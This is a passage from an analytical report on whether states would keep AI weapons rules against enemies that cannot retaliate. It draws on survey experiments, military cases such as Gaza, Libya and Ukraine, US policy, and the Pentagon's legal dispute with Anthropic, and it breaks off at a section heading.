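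Whether the state in the hills shows restraint therefore depends on how it fights and who supplies its weapons. If its infantry holds the villages, buys food there and relies on tips from residents, and if its arms suppliers object to autonomous drones, it has strong reasons to use them carefully. If it only wants to kill fighters from a distance and makes its own weapons, the civil war studies offer little reason to expect restraint apart from its leaders' own convictions, which their successors may not share.

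## Survey experiments on reciprocity and on AI weapons

Leaders without such convictions may still hold back if voters or foreign supporters would punish them for what their drones do. Political scientists test this with survey experiments. They write several versions of a short story about a war, give each person one at random, and ask everyone the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the story explains the difference. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in statistics on real wars.

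A survey experiment can show whether people object to a violation and whether their objection depends on the enemy. This helps to estimate k, the penalty that outsiders or voters impose for a violation in the game-theory model. It cannot be used to estimate q, the chance that they find out about a violation in a real war, or to show whether a government would care that they object.

### Americans' views when the enemy breaks the rules

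Americans' support for the laws of war seems to depend partly on the enemy's conduct. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (2015) tested whether public opinion creates pressure to comply with these laws. The results gave "qualified support" to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. Chu's *A Clash of Norms?* (2019) found in experiments on the treatment of prisoners of war that Americans' preferences depended on how the enemy behaved.

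The effect Chu found was largest among people who believed that the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. These people seem to have understood the treaty as a deal that the other side also has to keep, although the Geneva Conventions apply "in all circumstances". If voters read an AI weapons treaty the same way, ratifying it could make them pay more attention to the enemy's conduct.

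Earlier studies had found no such effect. Chu attributes this to their control groups, which read nothing about the enemy and so relied on their own assumptions. If most people in a control group already assume that the enemy tortures prisoners, their answers will be much like those of a group told that it does.

Conditional support can come from two motives. Some voters may fear that the enemy will mistreat captured Americans in return, while others may think that an enemy who treats prisoners decently deserves the same treatment. Only the first motive disappears when the enemy cannot retaliate. The armed group in the hills has never used an autonomous weapon, so a voter who cares about fairness could still want the state to keep its ban. But if the group has bombed a market, the same voter may feel that the state owes it nothing. Chilton's and Chu's results do not show which motive matters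 more.

Voters may also excuse violations in a cause they support. In a study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about a war between two hypothetical countries, almost half of Americans thought that soldiers who had killed innocent people should not go to prison if they were fighting for a just cause (Stanford News, 2019). A government at war with an armed group will nearly always tell its voters that the cause is just.

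Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?* used surveys from several countries that were at war or had recently been, and found that people who knew more about the laws of war were less likely to support abuses. This correlation may arise because knowing the law makes people less tolerant of abuses, or because people who already dislike abuses take more interest in the law.

### How foreign publics judge each side

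A government that buys its weapons abroad also has reason to care about public opinion there. In 2019, 6,258 adults in the United States, Britain and France took part in an experiment about a war between a foreign government and an armed opposition group. They read that the government was either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, and read a separate, similar report about the group. They then used a five-point scale to rate how each side was fighting. The table converts their answers to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

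| Country | Respondents | Approval of the government if violating / following the law | Approval of the opposition group if violating / following the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,009 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Britain | 2,198 | 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| France | 2,051 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.54 |

The researchers summarise this as a rise from about 0.35–0.40 to 0.55–0.60, although the figures for individual countries vary somewhat more. On the original five-point scale, compliance improved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

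The effect did not depend on what the adversary did. The study's supplement shows that the government gained about as much from obeying the law whether people read that the rebels obeyed it or broke it. The rebels also gained about as much from obeying the law whether the government did or not. Rebel violations did little to excuse the government overall. French respondents rated the government slightly higher, by about 0.03, when the rebels broke the law, but American and British respondents did not.

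This finding is more encouraging for the group in the hills than the results on Americans' views of their own side. Even if the group had also broken the law, a state that used forbidden drones could not count on foreigners to excuse it. People may reason about reciprocity mainly when their own soldiers are at risk and otherwise judge each side by what it does, which would explain the difference between the two sets of results. But this explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in the conduct described and the questions asked.

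Respondents were more willing to criticise violators than to punish them. On a seven-point scale from sanctions to aid, where 4 meant doing nothing, the average answer was 4.9 to 5.1 for sides that followed the law and 4.2 to 4.6 for sides that broke it, so even violators were slightly favoured for aid over sanctions. Few people wanted to send troops, though the share of Americans who would send them to help the rebels rose from 8.5 to 16 percent if the rebels followed the law.

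The researchers repeated the experiment with 549 Americans in 2024 and also varied how much the war affected American interests. When the stakes were high, compliance raised approval of the foreign government from 0.35 to 0.55. When they were low, approval rose only from 0.43 to 0.53. A campaign in remote hills would usually be a low-stakes war for foreigners, so compliance might affect their approval less.

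They would also have to hear about it. In the first year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, six leading American, British and French newspapers used a legal term such as "court" or "treaty" in 28 to 55 percent of their stories about the war. Few wars receive that much coverage. The experiment also presented the violations as reported fact, but a journalist in the hills might be unable to establish that they happened.

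These results support the idea behind Appel and Prorok's statistics, that foreign partners can restrain a government when its victims cannot. Foreign opinion looks more promising than domestic opinion as a substitute for retaliation, but only when the government being restrained needs something from abroad.

### Support for AI weapons when other countries build them

The first polls on autonomous weapons found that most people opposed them. About 55 percent of Americans did in a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 22 percent of nearly 18,800 people supported using such weapons in war. Support was higher in India (50 percent) and Israel (41 percent), which both have long-running armed conflicts.

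Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, argued that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In the paper's experiment, Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them or if the weapons would protect soldiers.

The effect of foreign competition still appears in newer surveys, after a decade of progress in AI. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons, a broader category than autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported developing them and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them.

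*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) tested the same idea with 2,500 Americans, some of whom read that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Both kinds of news raised support for the weapons. A desire for protection alone would not easily explain the effect of news about allies, since few Americans expect an ally to attack. Respondents may also see other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are normal or inevitable.

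Learning about foreign programmes made Americans want AI weapons more but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The two views are compatible, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma can want to arm and also want limits on both sides.

An armed group without AI weapons gives voters no such reason to want them. But the state will probably have built its drones with a stronger rival in mind, and voters who accepted them as a response to China or Russia may not object when the army uses them against someone weaker. These surveys also mostly asked about developing the weapons, which is easier to approve of than breaking a treaty.

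### The risk of hitting the wrong people

One experiment described a war against an enemy that could not respond in kind. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot selects the target or one that selects its own target. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

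| What people read about the risk | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | About 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 65% |

The last three figures are estimates calculated from the study's odds ratios. The difference between the last two groups is not statistically significant.

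The 7 percent shows that people can dislike autonomous weapons even when they have no retaliation to fear. However, respondents could reject the autonomous drone without endangering UN troops, because the piloted drone would also keep them out of danger. Many also assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans on average put this risk at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

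Most people preferred the autonomous drone once they read that it was even modestly safer for civilians. Public opposition would then restrain a government only while the software is worse than a pilot, or while people believe it is. About a third still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer, so some of the aversion has other sources. Concern about accountability does not seem to be the main one. In a further survey, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but reading that officers would answer for unlawful killings did not make the drone more popular.

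Much of this research used American respondents and terrorist targets, which may have inflated support for the weapons. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries.

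This is the closest any experiment has come to comparing a weak enemy with a strong one. If people assumed that the state could retaliate with autonomous weapons and the terrorists could not, the result suggests that the threat of retaliation has little influence on opinion. But two effects might have cancelled out. People may be more willing to use autonomous weapons on terrorists because terrorists cannot do the same, and more willing to use them on an aggressive state because it is more dangerous.

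Public support may also depend on how much people know about the victims. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes earlier experiments in which American drone strikes had the most support among people who read nothing about the targets' appearance or background. Lushenko and co-authors have since run an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how words or pictures present the targets and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. They had not published results by November 2025.

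### Human control and targeting software

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. This was an ordinary survey rather than an experiment, so it did not test the effect of error rates or of different enemies. People rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). A system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

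People were more comfortable with software that identifies targets for air strikes than with autonomous weapons, so public opinion would put less pressure on AI targeting support.

The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was good for society. The second best was a hawkish view of foreign policy. Moral opposition to letting machines kill made almost no difference to support for the six uses overall, but it lowered support for the fully autonomous system. Even for that system, seeing AI as beneficial was linked to support about four times as strongly as moral opposition was linked to lower support. If people come to like the AI they use at work and at home, they may grow more tolerant of its use in war.

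Chinese respondents were more supportive than others in the four-country experiment, and support was also comparatively high in China and Taiwan in the nine-country survey. But in the earlier Ipsos poll, 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. The questions were too different to show whether opinion in China has changed. None of the three multi-country surveys on AI weapons tested opinion during a war in which the respondents' own side was using such weapons against a weaker enemy.

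### What officers think

Officers' views matter more than most voters' because officers would plan the attacks and advise on whether to keep a rule. Carpenter's early survey found particularly strong opposition to autonomous weapons in the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read a series of scenarios about a large war against an equally strong enemy. The scenarios varied nine features of an AI system, including its precision, the degree of human control and who else used such systems. The officers then rated how much they trusted the system.

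Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more if humans kept some control and if international rules governed it. They may see such rules as a sign that a system is safe to use, which would be in tension with the American government's case against new legal limits. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more when adversaries used it too, but the article does not report adversaries' use among the main influences on trust.

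These results provide little evidence about whether officers would keep a rule that put them at a disadvantage. An officer can trust a system to work without wanting to use it illegally, and the enemy in every scenario was strong enough to fight back.

### Question wording

Survey questions can create some of the opinions they are supposed to measure. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) tested this on Americans. Asking people whether they would support a war crime worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations, perhaps because the question implied that the crime was a legitimate option. Telling them about earlier findings of public support for war crimes could raise support further.

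The dispute began partly with an experiment on Iran by Sagan and Valentino. According to UMass Amherst, it appeared to show that Americans would support an attack on a city full of Iranian civilians, even if it used nuclear weapons and killed up to two million people. Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a key question with some variations and concluded that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians. The Belfer Center calls their findings more optimistic.

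Carpenter and Horowitz had a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Carpenter criticised Horowitz's experiment, and Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which credits Carpenter's survey as the starting point for the work. Both ways of asking have drawbacks. A question without context may measure a general dislike of war, while a scenario about terrorists in a village may push people towards using whatever weapon the researchers offer.

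Random assignment partly answers these objections. If a question makes war crimes seem acceptable, it does so for everyone in the experiment, so the difference between the groups can still be informative and is more trustworthy than the percentage who approve. But wording can distort the comparison if it affects one group more than another, as Chu's criticism of the earlier control groups shows.

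### Whether opinion changes policy

Even an accurate measure of public opinion is of limited use unless governments pay attention to it. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites experiments that suggest they do. In these experiments, high-level politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and public resistance made officers more wary of recommending force.

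Their own experiment, with 1,046 Americans, shows that people judge a military strike by the weapon used as well as by its results. The number of civilian deaths had the strongest effect on support for a strike. But when casualties and effectiveness were the same, people still preferred cluster munitions to chemical weapons, and chemical weapons to nuclear ones. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but campaigners could in principle attach a similar stigma to them.

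But leaders also shape opinion. Allison and colleagues note that support for arming Ukraine was at first strong in both American parties. When President Biden decided to send cluster munitions, more Democrats supported than opposed the decision, while most Republicans opposed it. If voters follow their party on a weapon that many of the country's allies have banned, a president who breaks a rule on AI weapons can probably keep much of the party's support. Public opinion is then a stronger restraint when a prominent politician or general speaks out against the violation. Where a government controls the press, as in Russia, public opinion may hardly restrain it at all.

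### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied whether the enemy could retaliate with AI weapons. Researchers have varied whether rivals are developing such weapons, and whether the enemy is a state or a terrorist group, but neither change isolates the ability to retaliate.

A better experiment could tell people in the United States, Britain and Israel that their country has ratified a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and is now at war. At random, some would read that the enemy has such weapons but has not used them, and others that it has none. The experiment would also randomly vary whether the enemy can reach the country's own soldiers and towns. Every version would give the same enemy name and past conduct, the same error rate for their country's autonomous drones, and the same number of soldiers the drones could save. People would then say whether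 they approve of breaking the ban and whether breaking it would change their vote.

The researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version in each country to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. If approval of a violation were clearly higher when the enemy had no such weapons, voters' support for the rule would rest partly on fear of retaliation. If approval were the same in both versions, retaliation would matter less to voters than Chilton's results suggest, and a government that broke the ban in the hills would face about as much opposition at home as one that broke it against an equally armed enemy.

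## How AI weapons are used and restrained in current wars

Armies already use AI to find targets, and some may have let drones choose whom to attack. No AI weapons treaty is in force, because the review conference of November 2026 agreed only to keep drafting. Current wars can therefore show how states apply the general laws of war and their own policies to AI weapons, but not whether they would comply with a treaty.

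### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

The war in Gaza is the best-documented case, and it mainly involves AI that supports targeting. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described several Israeli programs in the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. He based his account on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely a person was to be in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him.

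At its peak, Lavender's list reportedly held about 37,000 names. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them act on the list without examining the data behind each name. By then, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

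If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures only illustrate how little review the reported procedure required. The error rate also leaves out bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified militants. According to the officers, the army at first allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

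The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definitions. The two accounts of human review may both be true, since an army can require such a check while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The two accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile, and outsiders cannot inspect it. The increase in the speed of target production is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting.

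Hamas had no comparable software and no air force. Its rockets and about 250 hostages do not seem to have limited how Israel used the programs. The lack of retaliation in kind may have made loose review easier, but the officers attributed the loose review to constant pressure from their superiors for more targets and a desire for revenge after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023.

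In May 2024 the United States, Israel's main arms supplier, applied some pressure by holding back a shipment of heavy bombs because Israel planned to attack the crowded city of Rafah. The dispute was about the bombs and the city, not about how Israel chose its targets. Partners who care about civilian deaths may therefore do little to enforce a rule on targeting software unless they can connect the deaths to the software.

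### The drones in Libya

News reports often describe an attack in Libya in 2020 as the first by an autonomous weapon. Troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from forces of the UN-recognised government, which Turkey supported. In March 2021 the UN experts who monitor Libya's arms embargo reported that drones had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. They named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among the weapons used and said its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

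The experts did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target or killed anyone in Libya. The sentence that made the case famous covers both remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons, and the experts did not specify which hit the convoys. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Wreckage shows the weapon was in Libya, but not whether it was operating autonomously.

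Haftar's side had also used armed drones and air defences supplied from abroad, although Turkish-backed forces had destroyed much of this equipment by the time of the retreat. The experts' firmest finding was about the delivery of the Kargu-2, which they treated as a breach of the embargo. It was far easier for them to prove that the weapon had been brought into the country than to prove how it had been used. Breaches of a ban on owning autonomous weapons would likewise be easier to prove than breaches of a limit on their use, except where a software change makes an ordinary drone autonomous.

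### Iran, Venezuela and Sudan

The Associated Press reported that Israel used AI to sort through intelligence and help find targets before it attacked Iran in June 2025. Iran replied with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Iran could hurt Israel, but it could not retaliate with similar targeting software, and nothing suggests that either side saw the missiles as a response to Israel's use of AI.

The United States has since used AI in two operations against much weaker opponents, Venezuela and Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions a push to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as these. Both countries could resist to some extent. Iran shot down an American F-15E on the night of 2 April 2026, and the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That loss gave the United States a reason to send fewer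 pilots, which if anything makes autonomous aircraft more attractive.

The American system with the clearest role in targeting is the Maven Smart System, software built to combine intelligence and help find targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The decision shows that the military relies on the software, but not how long officers spend reviewing its recommendations.

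The war in Sudan provides little evidence about AI weapons. Both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, have long-range drones from foreign suppliers and have used them on cities far from the front. But a crew can steer such a drone or send it to fixed coordinates, and public reports do not establish that the drones in Sudan choose their own targets. The air war is also not entirely one-sided, although the civilians under attack cannot retaliate.

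### Ukraine and Russia, which can answer in kind

Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Both armies are making their drones more autonomous, even though each can copy what the other does within months. This suggests that the threat of retaliation in kind is not enough to restrain AI weapons.

The main reason to make drones more autonomous is that most need a continuous radio connection to a person who steers them and chooses the target, and jamming, hills or distance can break it. A drone that recognises its target can finish the attack after losing the connection. Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed for an attack. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

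Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. Russia is also developing the V2U, a drone meant to operate with full autonomy. How far Russia has got is unclear, even within the CSIS analysis. It says in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest. It later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two passages may differ on how much a drone must do without help to count as fully autonomous, which a treaty would also have to define.

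Two explanations of this race lead to different forecasts. Both governments might prefer a war without autonomous drones but not trust each other to hold back. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty with good inspections could help. Alternatively, at least one government might prefer a war in which both sides have the drones, because it is short of trained crews or loses too many drones to jamming. In the game-theory model, P would then be at least as high as R for that government, so the threat of retaliation could not deter it. Russia's opposition to a treaty fits the second explanation somewhat better, though a government can also oppose a treaty because it expects others to cheat.

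Russia and Ukraine are both handing more of the work to machines, even though each can respond in kind. Military usefulness may therefore explain much of what happened both there and in Gaza, and Hamas's inability to respond in kind may not be the main reason Israel relied so heavily on its software. The comparison is rough, because the drones in Ukraine mostly hunt soldiers and vehicles near a front line, while Lavender picked out individuals whom the air force then often bombed at home. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has promised to limit autonomy in this war, so their conduct does not show that reciprocity fails to protect a rule that both sides have accepted.

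### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires realistic testing and training for each system. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

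The US directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. Senior officials must review certain systems before the military develops or fields them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review if the military need is urgent. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the waiver and points out that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate".

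For at least its first decade, the review seems to have stopped no weapons, because none went through it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the rules had not yet required a review of any weapon. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that this was still the case shortly before the 2023 update, as confirmed by Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had studied public opinion on killer robots and later worked at the Pentagon. The prospect of a review may have discouraged officers from proposing weapons that would need one. Or the technology may not have been ready, in which case the policy had nothing to restrain.

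The technology is now much closer to ready, and the government is rewriting the policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what any new text requires.

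Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks to American troops and allies of hastily updating the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reports that his argument focuses on harm to Americans and their allies. That concern would still apply in a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate, because a faulty drone can hit its own side. But it would offer the enemy's civilians less protection if the drones flew where no American or allied troops were nearby.

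Congress may write some limits into law, and a president could not change those limits by memorandum. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it off. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

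Meanwhile the military is preparing to use far more of these weapons. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, later in 2026). If Legro is right about military culture, such a command will probably resist limits on its weapons.

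### Policies in other countries

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase about judgment, that wording lets the government decide how much involvement a situation requires. France has said it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it allows partial autonomy under human command.

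China told the CCW in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its definition covers weapons that cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to do more than people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by complying.

None of these policies depends on whether the enemy has autonomous weapons, so as written they would protect the armed group in the hills. But they are vague enough that a government could claim to be following them in almost any war, and each government judges its own compliance. Governments can also change their own rules, as American presidents did three times in twelve years with the rules for drone strikes outside war zones.

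### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also limit how an army uses their products through their terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

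| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms for AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Anthropic to accept such terms by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A court in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation |
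| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier with its own limits might disable a model that the military depends on. It cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

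The two courts applied different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

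The appeals court in Washington applied a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found that a supplier with good motives can still be a risk under that law, because the test is whether it can change how its product works. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception rather than a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

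That designation remains in force. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

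The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how an army fights. An officer also needs to know during an operation that the software will work. But a contract for "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and no treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. The most specific American limit is the Pentagon's own directive, which it is now rewriting.

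The dispute is discouraging for people who cannot retaliate. In the game-theory model, outsiders restrain a state by penalizing violations. Here the government penalized the outsider, Anthropic, which says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, and other suppliers will have noticed. Anthropic's two bans would also have given an armed group abroad only partial protection, because the surveillance clause covered only Americans and the weapons clause did not rule out AI targeting support.

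### Microsoft and the Israeli army

Microsoft had more success restricting a smaller customer, an Israeli intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, saying its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

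A supplier acted on behalf of victims who could not retaliate, but only after journalists had exposed the practice, nearly two years into the war. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use another cloud company. A supplier can restrain an army for long only if the army cannot easily replace it or if the other suppliers have the same terms. A common standard is conceivable because only a handful of companies make the strongest AI models, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives each of them a reason not to be the first to adopt one.

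### Records of who chose the target

After a strike, the weapon's log and the officers' messages could show whether a person or a program chose the target, but the attacker holds both. Disagreement over terms makes this evidence harder to interpret. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them. Under that definition, a system like Lavender would count as an autonomous weapon if it could order strikes itself, but not if an officer took 20 seconds to approve each one.

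The known cases are also a poor sample. The public knows about Lavender because Israeli officers talked to Israeli journalists. A Russian or Sudanese officer would take a much greater risk by doing the same, so the lack of similar reports from those armies doesn't show that they are more careful. Restraint is probably under-reported too, because a decision not to launch an autonomous drone leaves no physical evidence.

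The Senate committee's bill would fill part of this gap for one country. It would require the military to record the data and logic behind each system's choice of targets, and to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could show Congress whether officers had overruled the software or merely approved its proposals. They would help people in the hills only if Congress or a court acted on them, because the group itself would have no right to see them.

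## What the evidence predicts for each kind of AI weapons rule

Each AI weapons rule needs its own forecast, because the incentive to break it and the chance of being caught vary. A government fighting an armed group in the hills has no reason to break a ban on letting AI launch nuclear missiles. But if a rule set a minimum time for checking each proposed target, the government could break it hundreds of times a day without anyone outside the army noticing.

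### What made earlier arms control work

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. It argues that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible relative to its military value. Whether the limit then works depends on how clear it is, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether states can check on one another, and how many states have to agree. Its legal form has made little difference. Complete bans did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For example, early twentieth-century restrictions on how navies and air forces could use submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime.

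Scharre and Lamberth also write that "the fear of enemy reprisal" restrains armies in the heat of war, and international disapproval does not. If fear of reprisal were the only restraint, no rule could hold against an enemy that cannot retaliate. But they allow elsewhere that a state's own norms can restrain it, and the limits on air strikes in Afghanistan show that the need for local cooperation can too.

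When the victim cannot retaliate, someone has to be able to publish evidence of violations, because voters, judges and arms suppliers need to see it. Secret intelligence is good enough between rivals who can retaliate, since they check on each other so that they can stop complying in time if the other side cheats.

Five questions turn the earlier findings into a forecast:

1. How much would a violation gain the state against this particular enemy?
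2. Could outsiders see it?
3. Who besides the victim could punish it?
4. Who in the chain of command could commit it?
5. How clear is the line?

Military gain is the first question because it explains so much of the record on gas, mines and drones. If the gain is close to zero, the rule will probably hold whatever the other answers are. If it is large, visibility and punishment matter together, since a heavy penalty won't deter a violation that nobody can detect. The last two questions adjust the forecast. A rule that any soldier can break will have more isolated violations, and a vague rule lets a government deny that it broke anything.

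The answers on visibility depend on whether investigators can tell that a machine, and not a person, chose a target.

### Inspecting weapons before an attack

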